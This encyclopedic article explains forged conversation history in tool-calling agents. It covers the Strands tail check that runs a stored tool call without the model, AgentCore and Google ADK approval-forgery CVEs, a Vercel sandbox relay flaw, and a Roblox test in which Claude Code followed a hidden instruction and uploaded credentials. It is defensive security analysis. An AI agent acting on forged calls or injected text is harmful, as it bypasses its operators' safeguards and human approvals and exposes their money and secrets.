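# Untrusted conversation history in tool-calling AI agents

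## Message history and the tool-calling loop

A tool-calling agent is a program that lets a large language model act on other software, such as by looking up an order, sending an email or changing a database record. The model only produces output. Ordinary code, usually from a library called an agent framework, runs the function, or tool, that the model names and returns the result. This code also keeps a message history, an ordered list of what the user wrote, which tools the model called and what those tools returned. The agent rereads this list at every step to keep track of the work.

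Agents generally act on their message history without checking who wrote each entry. This is safe while the application is the only writer, but often others can write to the history too. A chat page may keep it in the customer's browser, or several services may share the database that holds it. An outsider may then be able to add a tool call that the model never made, an approval that no human gave, or a result that no tool returned. In 2026, flaws of this kind came to light in agent products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Pydantic. They all result from how agents use their history, which they rely on because language models by default keep nothing between calls.

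### What the model knows when the application calls it

An application normally reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface through which one program sends a request and another returns a response. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state* and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, requests are stateless by default, meaning that nothing carries over from one to the next, so the application has to send the full conversation every time. When a user types a third question into a chat window, the application keeps the conversation continuous by sending the first two questions and both answers along with it.

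It also means that the model has no memory of its own to check the list against. If an entry falsely shows the assistant promising a refund yesterday, the model has no separate record to contradict it. Developers openly rely on this. OpenAI shows them how to write a past conversation by hand, using a knock-knock joke in which the developer writes the assistant's "Who's there?". Anthropic tells them that earlier assistant messages need not come from its model, Claude.

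Anthropic does restrict how the message list can end. Developers could once end it with a partial assistant message, called a "prefill", which Claude would then continue. Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept prefills, but the API returns an error for all other models. Developers can still include assistant messages they wrote themselves anywhere earlier in the list.

### The loop

A tool is a function that the application offers to the model by sending its name, a description and a schema of its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The model does not receive the tool's implementation. Anthropic runs that code on its own servers for a few tools, such as web search. This section covers the great majority of cases, in which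 the developer's application runs it.

The application sends the model the history, the tool list and usually a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The model returns text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured record that names a tool and gives its arguments. The dispatcher, the part of the framework that runs tools, then processes any tool calls. *Agent Loop*, the documentation for AWS's open-source framework Strands Agents, describes this step as validating the request, looking up the tool in a registry, executing it and formatting the result. The framework appends the result to the history and calls the model again. A model turn is one call to the model together with the output it returns.

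In outline:

```
def run_agent(history, tools):
    while True:
        reply = call_model(system_prompt, history, tools)  # one model turn
        history.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        for call in reply.tool_calls:                      # the dispatcher
            output = tools[call.name](call.arguments)
            history.append(tool_result(call.id, output))
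```

Real implementations add error handling and limits. Anthropic supplies a "tool runner" that performs these steps and stops when a reply contains no tool call, or after a maximum number of rounds if the developer sets one. In a hand-written loop on the same API, the test in the fifth line checks the `stop_reason` field, and the loop continues while its value is `tool_use`.

The dispatcher in this outline runs only the calls in `reply`, which the model has just returned, so a model turn comes before every tool run. Some frameworks also inspect the tail, the last message or messages of the stored history. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a product in which a tool call found there could run without a model turn.

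### A refund, message by message

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with two tools, `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`. (OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests issuing refunds as one use for tools.) A customer writes in because the lamp from order 1042 arrived broken. By the end of the exchange, the history holds six messages.

| No. | Role label | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | the customer | text: a request for the money back on order 1042 |
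| 2 | assistant | the model | tool call `call_01`: `lookup_order`, order 1042 |
| 3 | tool | the dispatcher | result for `call_01`: delivered, 40 dollars paid |
| 4 | assistant | the model | tool call `call_02`: `issue_refund`, order 1042, 40 dollars |
| 5 | tool | the dispatcher | result for `call_02`: refund issued |
| 6 | assistant | the model | text: confirmation for the customer |

This exchange took three model turns. The model received only message 1 on the first turn, messages 1 to 3 on the second, and messages 1 to 5 on the third. Each turn was a fresh call, and only the message list connected them.

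The third column is for the reader. In a basic history like this, the stored records have a role label, which doesn't reliably identify the author even when everybody is honest. The table follows one of OpenAI's formats, which gives tool results their own role, but Anthropic's format and the one that Strands Agents documents put them in a message with the role "user". In the Strands sample, a calculator multiplies 25 by 48, and its answer, 1200, enters the history under the same label as the words a person typed.

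Whoever writes a message record sets its role label, so the label doesn't prove where the message came from. The word "assistant" in message 4 looks the same whether a framework copied it from a model's reply or a stranger typed it by hand.

The application also can't count on the model to notice a forged entry. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes to measure, from a model's internal state, what role the model assigned to passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning. The passages scored 83 percent on average as the model's own reasoning with all role tags removed, and 85 percent with explicit tags marking them as user text, so the correct label made no useful difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two cues a model can use, the content of a message and the structural markers around it, and finds that faking both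 generally fools models. An entry forged in the message history can fool a model even more easily, because it needs no fake structure. The framework formats it with the genuine markers for whatever role the entry names.

Each tool result must carry the identifier of the call it answers, because a single reply can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. The field is `tool_call_id` or `call_id` in OpenAI's formats and `toolUseId` in Strands. Matching identifiers link a result to its call, but they are not evidence of who wrote either record, since a person who writes both can give them the same identifier.

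If the list stopped after message 4, it would end in a dangling tool call, one with no matching result. This is normal, and in a healthy run it lasts only until the payment system answers. But a crash can leave the history in this state, as can a pause while a human decides whether to allow the refund. Any code that later loads the list must handle the unfinished call.

In message 4, the order number and the amount are both arguments, so whoever writes the tool call chooses them. When the application already knows the order, OpenAI recommends that the refund function take no parameters and that the application's own code supply the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also gives a forger fewer arguments to choose.

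### Where a history comes from, and who can write to it

With server-held history, the application stores the message list and the caller sends only new messages. With client-held history, the caller keeps the list and returns it with each request. Because a server can store a list that someone else wrote, it is more useful to identify each source a history can come from and who can change it than to classify histories by where they are stored.

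| Where the agent gets its history | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the running server | the application's own code, and any caller whose messages that code copies in unchecked |
| Database | every service and account with write access, plus any caller whose messages the application saves as they arrive |
| Snapshot file (a saved copy of an agent's state) | anyone who can change the file in storage, or who can get the application to load a different one |
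| Queue (a channel through which programs pass each other jobs) | every program with permission to post to it |
| Request body from a browser | the caller, from the first entry to the last |

Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* likewise classifies history as trusted if the application produces it or keeps it in storage that only the application can write to. It classifies history from a request body, a queue or a shared store as untrusted, along with any snapshot from a source outside the developer's control.

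The word "only" makes that rule harder to follow than it looks. *Chatbot Message Persistence*, part of the documentation for AI SDK, a widely used toolkit for building chat applications, contains a sample server route that takes the message list from the request body, passes it to the model, and then saves the whole list with the new reply at the end. The saved history is well-formed and sits in the application's own database, but nearly all of it came from the browser.

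The same guide also has a stricter version, in which the browser sends only the new message and the server loads the rest from storage. This leaves two gaps for the developer to close. First, the caller still composes the new message, including its role label. The sample validates messages by comparing tool calls with the current tool definitions, which checks a record's form but not who produced it. Second, the caller chooses which conversation to load, and the guide leaves authorisation out of its scope, so a developer who copies the sample still needs to add a check that the caller may use that conversation.

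A store can be open to more writers than its designers expected. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns three tools that let Strands agents save and retrieve memories in a shared store. Only the namespace field separated one customer's memories from another's, and the tools exposed that field to the model as a parameter. These stores hold an agent's longer-term notes rather than its message history, but a history database can have the same flaw. If it separates customers only by a key that a caller can influence, any customer could write to another's history.

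A developer can also leave storage to the model's provider. OpenAI offers a conversation object that stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a durable identifier, and a simpler method in which each request points to the previous response. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. With any of these methods, the application no longer resends old entries on every call, but if it forwards a forged message as new, the provider will store that too.

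### Why the browser so often sends everything

Letting the browser hold the record of what the server did is a common default. According to the AI SDK's *Send Custom Body from useChat*, the `useChat` component, which manages the conversation inside a web page, sends all messages to the server with each request unless the developer configures it otherwise. In a conversation without tools, the request for the tenth question carries nineteen messages, eighteen of which the server has already seen.

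The reason is mostly convenience. *Saving AI SDK v5 Chat Messages in Redis*, from Upstash, a company that sells database hosting, attributes the practice to the component keeping messages in memory by default, which works well for demos and quick local setups. The practice also suits the model APIs, which require the full list of messages on every call. The browser already has that list in order to display it, so a server that forwards it to the model needs no database or record of sessions, and any copy of the server can answer any request.

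Moving the message list to the server takes extra work, and the usual reason for doing it has little to do with forgery. AI SDK recommends sending only the last message because this reduces the data sent with each request and can improve performance. A team with short conversations and a fast connection could reasonably decide that the change is unnecessary.

Under the default, all six messages are in the customer's browser after the refund, including the two results that the shop's own systems produced. When the customer asks another question, the browser sends the list back to the server. The server kept no copy to compare it with, and the customer controls the machine that sent it.

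### Prompt injection, for comparison

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that causes the model to act against the wishes of its user or operator. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no direct access to the system plants the text in something the system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a CV.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, defines prompt injection more broadly in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, including any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The narrower sense is the useful one here. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to the models themselves, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He thinks it quite possible that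 nobody will ever fully close this gap.

In the refund example, a prompt injection might be a delivery note on order 1042 containing an instruction to refund 400 dollars. `lookup_order` would fetch the note, which would enter the history in message 3. That message would still be a genuine, correctly labelled tool result, and the attack would succeed only if the model followed the instruction. In a forged history, the record itself is false, because someone other than the model wrote message 4 or someone other than the dispatcher wrote message 3. Depending on how the framework treats such a record, the attack may succeed without the model following any injected instruction.

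## How a stored tool call runs without the model

In the basic loop, the dispatcher runs only the tool calls that the model has just returned. Some frameworks also allow direct dispatch, in which the dispatcher runs a tool call from the stored history without a new model turn. Agents often stop halfway through a job, and direct dispatch gives the framework a way to finish it.

### Why a framework would run an old tool call

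Suppose the shop's server crashes just after the model writes message 4, the call to `issue_refund`. When the server restarts, the history it loads ends in a dangling tool call. Because the history already contains the model's decision, the framework can complete the refund by running the stored call. Calling the model again would cost money and might produce a different answer.

Rerunning a stored tool call after a crash is risky even when nobody has tampered with the history. If the crash came after a payment to a customer but before the framework recorded it, rerunning the call pays the customer twice. Strands Agents has still been adding recovery code. Its *Changelog* lists an experimental checkpoint feature in the Python release of 22 April 2026 and a rebuilt `_fix_broken_tool_use` function in the release of 10 July.

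A pause for approval leaves the history in the same unfinished state. In Strands, a developer can register a hook, a function that the framework calls at a fixed point in the loop, and the hook can raise an interrupt just before a tool runs. According to Strands Agents, the agent then stops, returns the interrupt to the application, and continues from the same point once somebody has responded. The response could take minutes or days. If the framework then asked the model again, it might get a different call from the one the person reviewed, so it makes sense to run the stored one. Vercel's *AI SDK Harnesses* documentation describes a similar pause, which ends when the application sends an approval response for the same session.

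Other tools run outside the agent. AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use. In the draft of its version 1.1, *Tool Calls* makes the application responsible for executing any tool it advertised. Agno, another agent framework, pauses for tools marked as external until the developer's code attaches a result, according to its *External Tool Execution*.

AWS's managed agent service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, has "inline functions" that work in much the same way. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a blog post that AI models drafted and a person reviewed, the client runs the function and then sends a request containing the assistant's tool call followed by its result. A server that rejected all tool calls from clients would therefore break this feature.

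Resuming from a stored tool call is safe if the framework stored it after a model turn. Frameworks differ in how thoroughly they check this, and the Strands Python SDK (software development kit) does very little checking.

### The tail check in the Strands Python SDK

Strands calls each round of the tool-calling loop a cycle. Before calling the model in a cycle, the Python code checks the tail of the history. Simplified, the logic is:

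```
def cycle(history):
    if resuming_from_interrupt:
        reply = saved_tool_call_message      # stored by the agent itself
    elif has_tool_call(history[-1]):         # the tail check
        reply = history[-1]                  # no model turn
    else:
        reply = call_model(system_prompt, history, tools)
        history.append(reply)

    if reply.tool_calls:
        run_tools(reply.tool_calls, history) # the dispatcher; appends results
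        cycle(history)
```

The second branch lets a stored tool call run without the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools Without Running* (2026) gives the helper function's real name as `_has_tool_use_in_latest_message`. When the function finds a tool call in the last message, the loop uses that message unchanged, sets the stop reason to `tool_use` and runs the tool. A comment above the branch reads "Skip model invocation if the latest message contains ToolUse."

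A stop reason normally records why the model stopped generating. Strands Agents' reference page for this module, *strands.event_loop.event_loop*, defines `tool_use` as meaning that the model requested a tool. In the tail-check branch, the framework sets that value itself, and the forged call then follows the same path as a real one.

The first branch handles interrupts by restoring a message that the agent stored before it paused, which shows that a narrower rule than the tail check is possible. The tail check accepts whatever is in the last position. The Strands Agents documentation confirms that whoever writes the tool-call block therefore chooses both the tool and its arguments.

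An outsider still has to get a message into that position. Strands Agents documents four ways to invoke an agent: with a string, a list of content blocks, a list of whole messages, or nothing, in which case the agent continues from its existing history. A string is safe here because it enters the history as text. Both kinds of list can carry tool calls, and invoking the agent with nothing is only as safe as the stored history.

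A developer can open one of these routes by accident. trackr.live warns about entry-point code that reads a `prompt` field from the request and passes it straight to the agent. The developer expects a sentence, but a caller can send a list of content blocks instead unless the code checks the type. The line often includes a default greeting for requests with no prompt, which makes the code look safer than it is, because the default has no effect when the caller supplies a value.

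The Hacker News confirmed that the tail check was still in the repository's main branch on 5 August 2026. Anyone using a later release can search `event_loop.py` for the helper function's name. The documentation attributes direct dispatch only to the Python SDK, but it warns users of both the Python and TypeScript SDKs about forged tool results.

### The refund, with a forged last message

In the lamp example, the customer has received 40 dollars and the browser holds all six messages. Suppose the shop's agent runs on the Strands Python SDK and the server passes the browser's message list to it unchanged. The customer adds a seventh message.

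| No. | Role label | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | assistant | the customer | tool call `call_03`: `issue_refund`, order 1042, 4,000 dollars |
| 8 | tool | the dispatcher | result for `call_03`: refund issued |
| 9 | assistant | the model | text: confirmation for the customer |

The loop finds a tool call in message 7 and dispatches it. The next cycle begins only after the payment system returns a result. The history now ends in that result, so the loop calls the model for the first time. The model receives what looks like its own decision to refund $4,000, followed by a genuine result showing that the refund went through. With nothing to contradict this, it will probably write a polite confirmation.

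The customer didn't have to guess the tool's name or the layout of its arguments, because both were already in message 4, which the shop's own page had sent to the browser. The customer also didn't need to include the first six messages, since the tail check would have reacted the same way to a history containing only the forged message.

The attack could still fail at the last step. If `issue_refund` looks up what the customer paid and rejects any larger refund, the forged call produces an error. If the application sets the amount instead of taking it as an argument, the forger can trigger a refund but cannot choose its size. In both designs, ordinary code checks or sets the amount, and that code runs no matter how the call arrived.

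### The flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The best-documented real case involves AgentCore's harness, a ready-made agent loop that AWS runs for its customers. Customers configure the tools, and applications send requests through an interface called InvokeHarness. Security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found that InvokeHarness accepted a tool call in the final message of a request and that the event loop could then run the tool without calling the model. They told The Hacker News that the harness is built on the Strands Python code.

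AWS published the flaw as CVE-2026-18830 on 4 August 2026. It affected InvokeHarness before 31 July. To exploit it, an attacker needed valid credentials for the harness, and the harness had to have at least one tool. AWS stresses in its bulletin that an attacker could run only the tools available to the harness.

The first condition rules out anyone without credentials, but who has them depends on the deployment. In many deployments, the credentials would belong to the shop's own server, and customers would talk only to that server. A customer could then have exploited the flaw only if the server forwarded structured messages without checking them. In a company that gives employees direct access to a harness, every employee with access met the condition.

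The flaw scores 8.6 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 8.1 under version 3.1. The scores are high because, according to AWS's CVE record, an attack works over the network, is not complicated, requires only low privileges and needs no action from a second person, and the possible damage to confidentiality and integrity is rated high. The scores don't reflect which tools a customer had connected, so they are the same for an agent that looks up opening hours and one that moves money.

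AWS fixed the service by adding a check on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The check rejects a caller's tool call in the final message before the event loop receives it. It covers only the final message because legitimate requests can also contain tool calls. After a client runs an inline function, it sends a request containing the tool call followed by the result.

The fix doesn't change the Strands Python SDK, which developers also run on their own machines. It also doesn't cover AgentCore Runtime, the part of the service that hosts customers' agent code. According to AWS documentation quoted by trackr.live, Runtime "provides no server-side protection" against tool calls supplied by a caller, though it still authenticates callers and isolates the machines.

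In April 2026, well before the bulletin, someone proposed removing the shortcut from the Strands code, warning that tool calls injected from outside could run without the model. According to The Hacker News, the proposal was closed on 19 June without being merged. AWS told the researchers that the behaviour is the customer's responsibility. It has since documented the behaviour, but has issued no separate CVE or patch for Strands.

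In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, describes a practical problem this creates for security teams. Companies usually find weak components by matching an inventory of their software against published advisories. The inventory will show that an application contains Strands, but not whether the application feeds Strands a history that strangers can write to. There is also no patched version for a scanner to recommend.

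### The CoreBreak research

Ingber and Ivgi presented the AWS flaw at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. They call the wider pattern CoreBreak and found it in products from three companies. In each case, software ran a tool without checking that a model turn had authorised it. The talk's title, as listed by the security company Straiker, described agents as "credentials exfiltration vectors", meaning ways to steal passwords and keys, though whether a given agent can be used this way depends on its tools.

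The conditions for an attack differed considerably between companies. Exploiting AWS's flaw required an authenticated request, while exploiting the main flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit required write access to the session history, where an attacker could forge a human approval. The researchers sent working demonstrations to the vendors and told The Hacker News that they had not published them. The advisories and CVE records include no information on whether anyone used the flaws against a live system before they were fixed.

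Vercel's two flaws were in packages that connect AI SDK to the coding agents Codex (CVE-2026-64650) and OpenCode (CVE-2026-64651), and did not involve message history. These agents work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. A relay lets them call tools on the host machine outside, and it accepted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Malicious code in the sandbox, perhaps from a bad software dependency, could run a process with that path in its command line and then call host tools that look up secrets or deploy software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64650* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms that an attack required Linux and an active session. Both flaws have a severity score of 6.3. Vercel published fixes on 10 July 2026, in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and 1.0.28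 of the OpenCode package, and the relay now requires a one-time authorisation tied to a tool call that the model made. The CVE description of the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package by mistake.

The Vercel case shows that the fault doesn't depend on the message format. An attacker can write either a command line or a tool call in a history, and in both cases the software treated it as proof that a model had made a decision.

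AWS classified its flaw as improper input validation, while Google and Vercel classified theirs as incorrect authorisation. The first label suggests fixing the problem by inspecting input, and the second by checking permission when a tool runs.

### What direct dispatch skips

In Strands, a single function, `_handle_model_execution`, makes the model call. The source code shows that this function sends the system prompt along with the history and tool descriptions, and triggers the hooks that run before and after a model call. When the tail check finds a tool call, the loop dispatches it directly and never enters this function. Direct dispatch therefore bypasses any protection in the system prompt or these hooks, which may be most of the protection a developer has built.

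| Control | Where it acts | During direct dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | model call | never sent |
| The model's refusal | model call | no opportunity |
| Content filters and guardrails on the model | model call | do not run |
| Hooks before and after a model call | model call | do not run |
| Hooks before and after a tool call | tool run | still run |
| List of registered tools | dispatcher | still applies |
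| Checks inside the tool | tool's own code | still apply |
| Permissions of the agent's account | the system that the tool acts on | still apply |

If the shop's system prompt forbids refunds above 100 dollars, the rule has no effect on message 7, because no model reads it before the tool runs. For the same reason, even a model that would have refused the request every time in testing can't stop the call. A content filter that the application runs before starting the agent would still work, but a filter for abusive or manipulative language would have little to detect in an order number and an amount.

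Whether a hook checks a stored tool call depends on which event triggers it. AWS re:Post's *Using Strands hooks to deterministically control your agent* recommends hooks as controls, correctly noting that the model cannot opt out of them because the framework runs them every time the relevant event occurs. But direct dispatch skips the model call, so hooks attached to that call do not run. If a developer inspects each reply for suspicious refunds in a hook that runs after the model, that inspection protects only the normal route. The same inspection in a hook that runs before the tool would cover both routes, since direct dispatch rejoins the normal route before the tool runs. That hook can also raise an interrupt, so that the forged refund would stop and wait for a person.

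Of the remaining controls, the permissions of the agent's account are the broadest. A tool usually runs with the agent's permissions, not those of the person who sent the message. If the agent's account can refund any order in the shop, a forged call can too, unless the tool checks whose order it is. trackr.live advises developers to assume that an authenticated caller may be able to reach every tool the runtime can use, and to limit the tools and the account accordingly. That seems sensible for any agent that accepts structured messages, and it has no downside when the history is clean.

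### How this differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the model does decide to make the tool call, but hostile text influences the decision. Wysopal gives an example from another Black Hat talk, in which the games company Roblox described its internal testing of the coding agent Claude Code. The agent read a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue (a post in a project's bug tracker) and uploaded credentials to a public repository. In the company's monitoring software, this looked like a normal process making a normal network request. Because the upload happened through the model reading and acting on the hostile text, a more resistant model or a better filter might have prevented it.

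Neither would help against a forged call at the end of the history. Such a call also works the same way every time, and direct dispatch passes on exactly the arguments the forger wrote. An injected instruction, by contrast, may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and the model may change the details.

Prompt injection, however, is much easier to attempt, because the attacker only has to plant text. To forge a tool call, an attacker must put a structured record in the last position of the history. An outsider has no obvious way to do this if the application accepts only plain text from users and keeps control of the history. Direct dispatch therefore threatens far fewer agents than prompt injection does, but it is more reliable when an attacker can add such a record.

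Some defences work whether a model was tricked into calling a tool or never ran at all, because they limit what the tool can do once it runs. For example, after its tests, Roblox added sandboxes and network controls that could cut an agent off from production systems.

### Other ways to handle a dangling call

When a history ends in an unfinished tool call, current products may run the call or handle it in other ways, depending partly on why the work stopped.

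| What happens to the call | Where | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The framework runs it | Strands Python SDK | code of 5 August 2026 |
| The service rejects the request | AgentCore's InvokeHarness, for a caller's tool call | since 31 July 2026 |
| The framework waits for a result from outside | Agno, for tools marked as external | undated documentation |
| The framework waits for approval, and writes a substitute result if a person refuses | Vercel's harness packages, for tools on the host machine | undated documentation |

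Rejecting the request is the simplest safe choice when the tool call came from a caller who wasn't allowed to write one. It's less convenient after a crash, because the history still ends in the unfinished call, and every later attempt to load it will fail until someone repairs it.

A framework could also send the history to the model unchanged, but the model provider will often return an error. Anthropic's newer models, for instance, do not accept a message list that ends in a partial assistant message, and other providers may refuse a conversation whose last message comes from the assistant.

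The framework can get around this by adding a placeholder tool result, such as "this tool did not run", so the call is no longer dangling and the model can take its next turn. In Vercel's version, when a person refuses a call, the tool's code never runs, and the model receives a result that marks the execution as denied, with the reason if there is one. The same approach would work for the forged refund. The model would receive a result showing that the 4,000-dollar payment had not gone through. To try again, it would have to write a new call itself, and the system prompt and all the filters would apply.

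The placeholder has to be accurate, though. After a crash, the framework may not know whether the payment went through, and a result that wrongly reports failure could lead the model to issue a second refund. For tools that run outside the agent, Agno warns developers against the opposite error, reporting success for an operation that did not complete. For a payment, the framework would do better to record that the outcome is unknown and have the tool check with the payment system before anyone tries again.

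## Forged approvals and resumed runs

Many developers protect their riskiest tools by requiring a person to approve each call. In the lamp example, the shop could require a manager to confirm every refund, so that a model error or an injected instruction wouldn't be enough to send money out. But the manager's answer reaches the agent as another record in the history. Anyone who can write to that history may be able to forge the approval or change the refund the manager approved.

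### How a run pauses and resumes

Like Strands, Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK) pauses a run when a tool call needs approval and continues it once somebody answers. According to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a developer can require approval for every call to a tool, or write a function that uses the call's arguments to decide whether to ask for approval, for example only for reimbursements above 1,000.

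ADK's history consists of events, which Google defines as records of single points in the agent's run, such as a user message, a tool call, a tool result or an error. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, ADK adds an event containing an approval request. The request is a call to a special function, `adk_request_confirmation`, with its own identifier. The run then stops, and the application asks a person for approval, perhaps in a dialog box, an email or a chat message. The answer comes back as a response to the special function, with the request's identifier and a `confirmed` value of true or false.

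With a manager involved, the refund would leave roughly these records:

| Step | Who writes the record | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the model | tool call `call_02`: `issue_refund`, order 1042, 40 dollars |
| 2 | ADK | approval request `req_01`, with a copy of `call_02` inside it |
| 3 | the dispatcher | interim result for `call_02`: waiting for approval |
| 4 | the application, on the manager's behalf | approval record for `req_01`: confirmed |
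| 5 | the dispatcher | result for `call_02`: refund issued |

Step 2 copies the refund call into the request, so from then on the history contains both the model's own call and the copy. If no one tampers with the history, the two are always identical.

Google designed the flow so that the model takes no turn between steps 1 and 5. ADK's older mechanism for slow tools relied on the model to interpret the person's reply. The commit that introduced approvals, DeanChensj's *Add a tool confirmation flow that can guard tool execution* (2025), gave that job to ordinary code, which also leaves approval requests and responses out of what ADK sends to the model. This is mostly an improvement, because persuasive wording can't make code treat "maybe later" as consent. But the model also can't detect a strange approval, so the code that resumes the run has to do all the checking.

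### What an approval has to match

If the manager's yes is to count for `call_02` and nothing else, the framework has to tie it to that call in five ways.

| What must match | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Tool | a yes to a five-dollar voucher releases a refund |
| Arguments | a yes to 40 dollars releases 4,000 |
| Call identifier | one yes covers a second, identical refund |
| Agent | the support agent runs a tool meant only for the accounts agent |
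| Session | a yes in one customer's conversation counts in another's |

ADK's documentation tells developers how to fill in some of these fields. The response should carry the identifier of the approval request, and the message that delivers it names the application, the user and the session. With ADK's Resume feature, which continues a stopped run, the sender must also include the identifier of the run that produced the request. If that identifier is wrong, ADK starts a new run with the approval response instead of rejecting it. These rules help an honest application get its response to the right place. The response doesn't include the tool or its arguments, so ADK has to recover them from the history.

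An answer to an approval request can also carry data. In Google's time-off example, a manager can grant fewer days than the employee asked for, and the tool uses the lower number. This is good practice, but the number requested is one of the tool call's arguments, so anyone who can raise it in the history also raises the limit.

None of the five fields identifies the manager. Google's instructions allow either the user or the calling application to send the response, and the example request contains no proof of who made the decision. If the shop lets a customer's browser send the response, the customer can fill in every field correctly and approve their own refund. The application therefore has to check who is responding before it passes the response on.

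### The flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit

On 29 July 2026, Google published CVE-2026-18236, "Google-ADK Continuation Forgery", which affects ADK for Python. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the attacker must be able to manipulate events in the session history or inject new ones. Such an attacker could forge an approval and run tools without authorisation. Lutra Security's copy of the record, *Google-ADK Continuation Forgery* (2026), credits the report to Aviyam Ivgi, one of the two CoreBreak researchers.

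The record lists three checks that ADK failed to make. The most damaging omission for the shop is that ADK did not compare the arguments in the confirmation with those in the original tool call. Suppose an attacker waits until the manager has the request on her screen, then changes the amount in the stored copy from 40 dollars to 4,000. The manager sees 40 and clicks yes. ADK resumes the run from the altered copy and pays out 4,000 dollars, with a real manager's approval on file. The model's original call for 40 dollars is still in the history, so a simple comparison would have exposed the change.

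The CVE record doesn't include the Python code that recovered the call, but at least the Java version of ADK works as the example assumes. *Tool confirmation ID mismatch*, a bug report by yuhao101 about a different problem, describes Java code that extracts the call from the copy inside the approval request.

ADK also failed to check whether the tool needed approval at all. The shop would have no reason to ask a manager about `lookup_order`, so an approval for it should be treated as suspicious. Without this check, a forged approval could run tools that the developer had never put behind a human decision. The attacker could write both the approval request and the approval without involving a model or a manager, which has the same effect as direct dispatch.

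ADK also did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent running it. This matters in applications with several agents, where developers limit the possible damage by giving each agent only the tools it needs. It is less clear how an attacker would have reached another agent's tool. In the September 2025 code, the dispatcher already raised an error if a tool's name was not in the set it received, so the weakness may have been in how ADK chose that set.

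#### Severity and preconditions

Google, the vendor, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, included no independent assessment when it appeared on 29 July. For its score, Google assumed a simple attack over the network that needs no privileges or action by another person and seriously damages both the application and other systems connected to it. Google set the exploit's maturity at "proof of concept", and reports of real attacks would have raised the score.

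The "no privileges" part deserves some scepticism. It fits an application that lets anonymous visitors add events to the history. If only the shop's servers can write to it, an attacker has to break into one of them or find a bug in the shop's code. As trackr.live points out, whether an attacker needs to log in depends on how the developer built the application.

Google calls ADK events immutable, but the attack in its CVE record depends on manipulating them, so the term doesn't guarantee that stored events can't be changed. Before the fix, the documentation described tool confirmation as experimental and listed two of ADK's session stores, `DatabaseSessionService` and `VertexAiSessionService`, as unsupported for it. A developer who followed the documentation would not have combined approvals with ADK's database store, where another service with write access could have edited events. That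 developer was more likely to be exposed through application code that copied a caller's events into the session.

#### Affected versions and the fix

The fix is in ADK for Python 2.5.0, which trackr.live dates to 16 July 2026, almost two weeks before the CVE appeared. Tool confirmation was added in version 1.14.0 on 10 September 2025 (release notes, *github google/adk-python v1.14.0*, 2025), so the flaw may have been in released versions for about ten months.

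OSV's version list is misleading. It goes back to version 0.1.0, long before ADK had approvals to forge, because the record has no known starting point for the flaw. It also omits every 2.x release, even though the affected range covers everything below 2.5.0. A team checking its exposure should use the range instead of the list.

The missing checks would catch the altered refund, because the copy no longer matches the original. They would do less against an attacker who can also forge the original call. That attacker could write a tool call for 4,000 dollars, a matching request and a matching approval, all for a tool that the agent has and that requires approval. Every comparison would succeed, but matching records, like matching identifiers, don't show who wrote them. Google's fix may go further than the three checks named in the CVE record.

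### A reported second route

trackr.live describes another flaw in ADK, which affects resumable mode, the setting that lets ADK continue a stopped run. There, ADK reportedly accepted tool calls inside events whose author was the user. These are odd records to find in a history. ADK gives the agent's name as author even on the approval requests that the framework writes itself, so a tool call from "the user" should stand out. If ADK treated one as unfinished work, an attacker wouldn't need to forge an approval at all, and the case would closely resemble the tail check in Strands.

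Google's CVE record doesn't confirm this. The description that OSV, NVD and Lutra Security all reproduce covers only the forged approvals and mentions neither resumable mode nor user-authored events. The only support for this claim about the code's behavior is therefore a blog post drafted by AI models, which is thin evidence. trackr.live says that version 2.5.0 closed both routes, so anyone who upgrades is protected either way. The uncertainty matters more to a team that stays on an older version and adds the three checks by hand, since those checks might leave the second route open. trackr.live advises companies to track the two routes as separate findings because an auditor who reads only the CVE would know about just one of them.

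### What an approval record can prove

Companies keep approval records partly so they can check later whether, for example, a shop's manager allowed a 4,000-dollar refund. trackr.live argues that, before version 2.5.0, an ADK approval record was not enough to establish this, because ADK did not ensure that it ran the same tool and arguments it had presented for approval.

Most of the old records are presumably accurate. But if the manager insists that she approved 40 dollars, her approval record can't show whether she is telling the truth. The shop needs evidence that could not have been changed by someone with access to the history. The email asking for her approval would help if it stated the amount, and so would the payment system's record of the amount paid.

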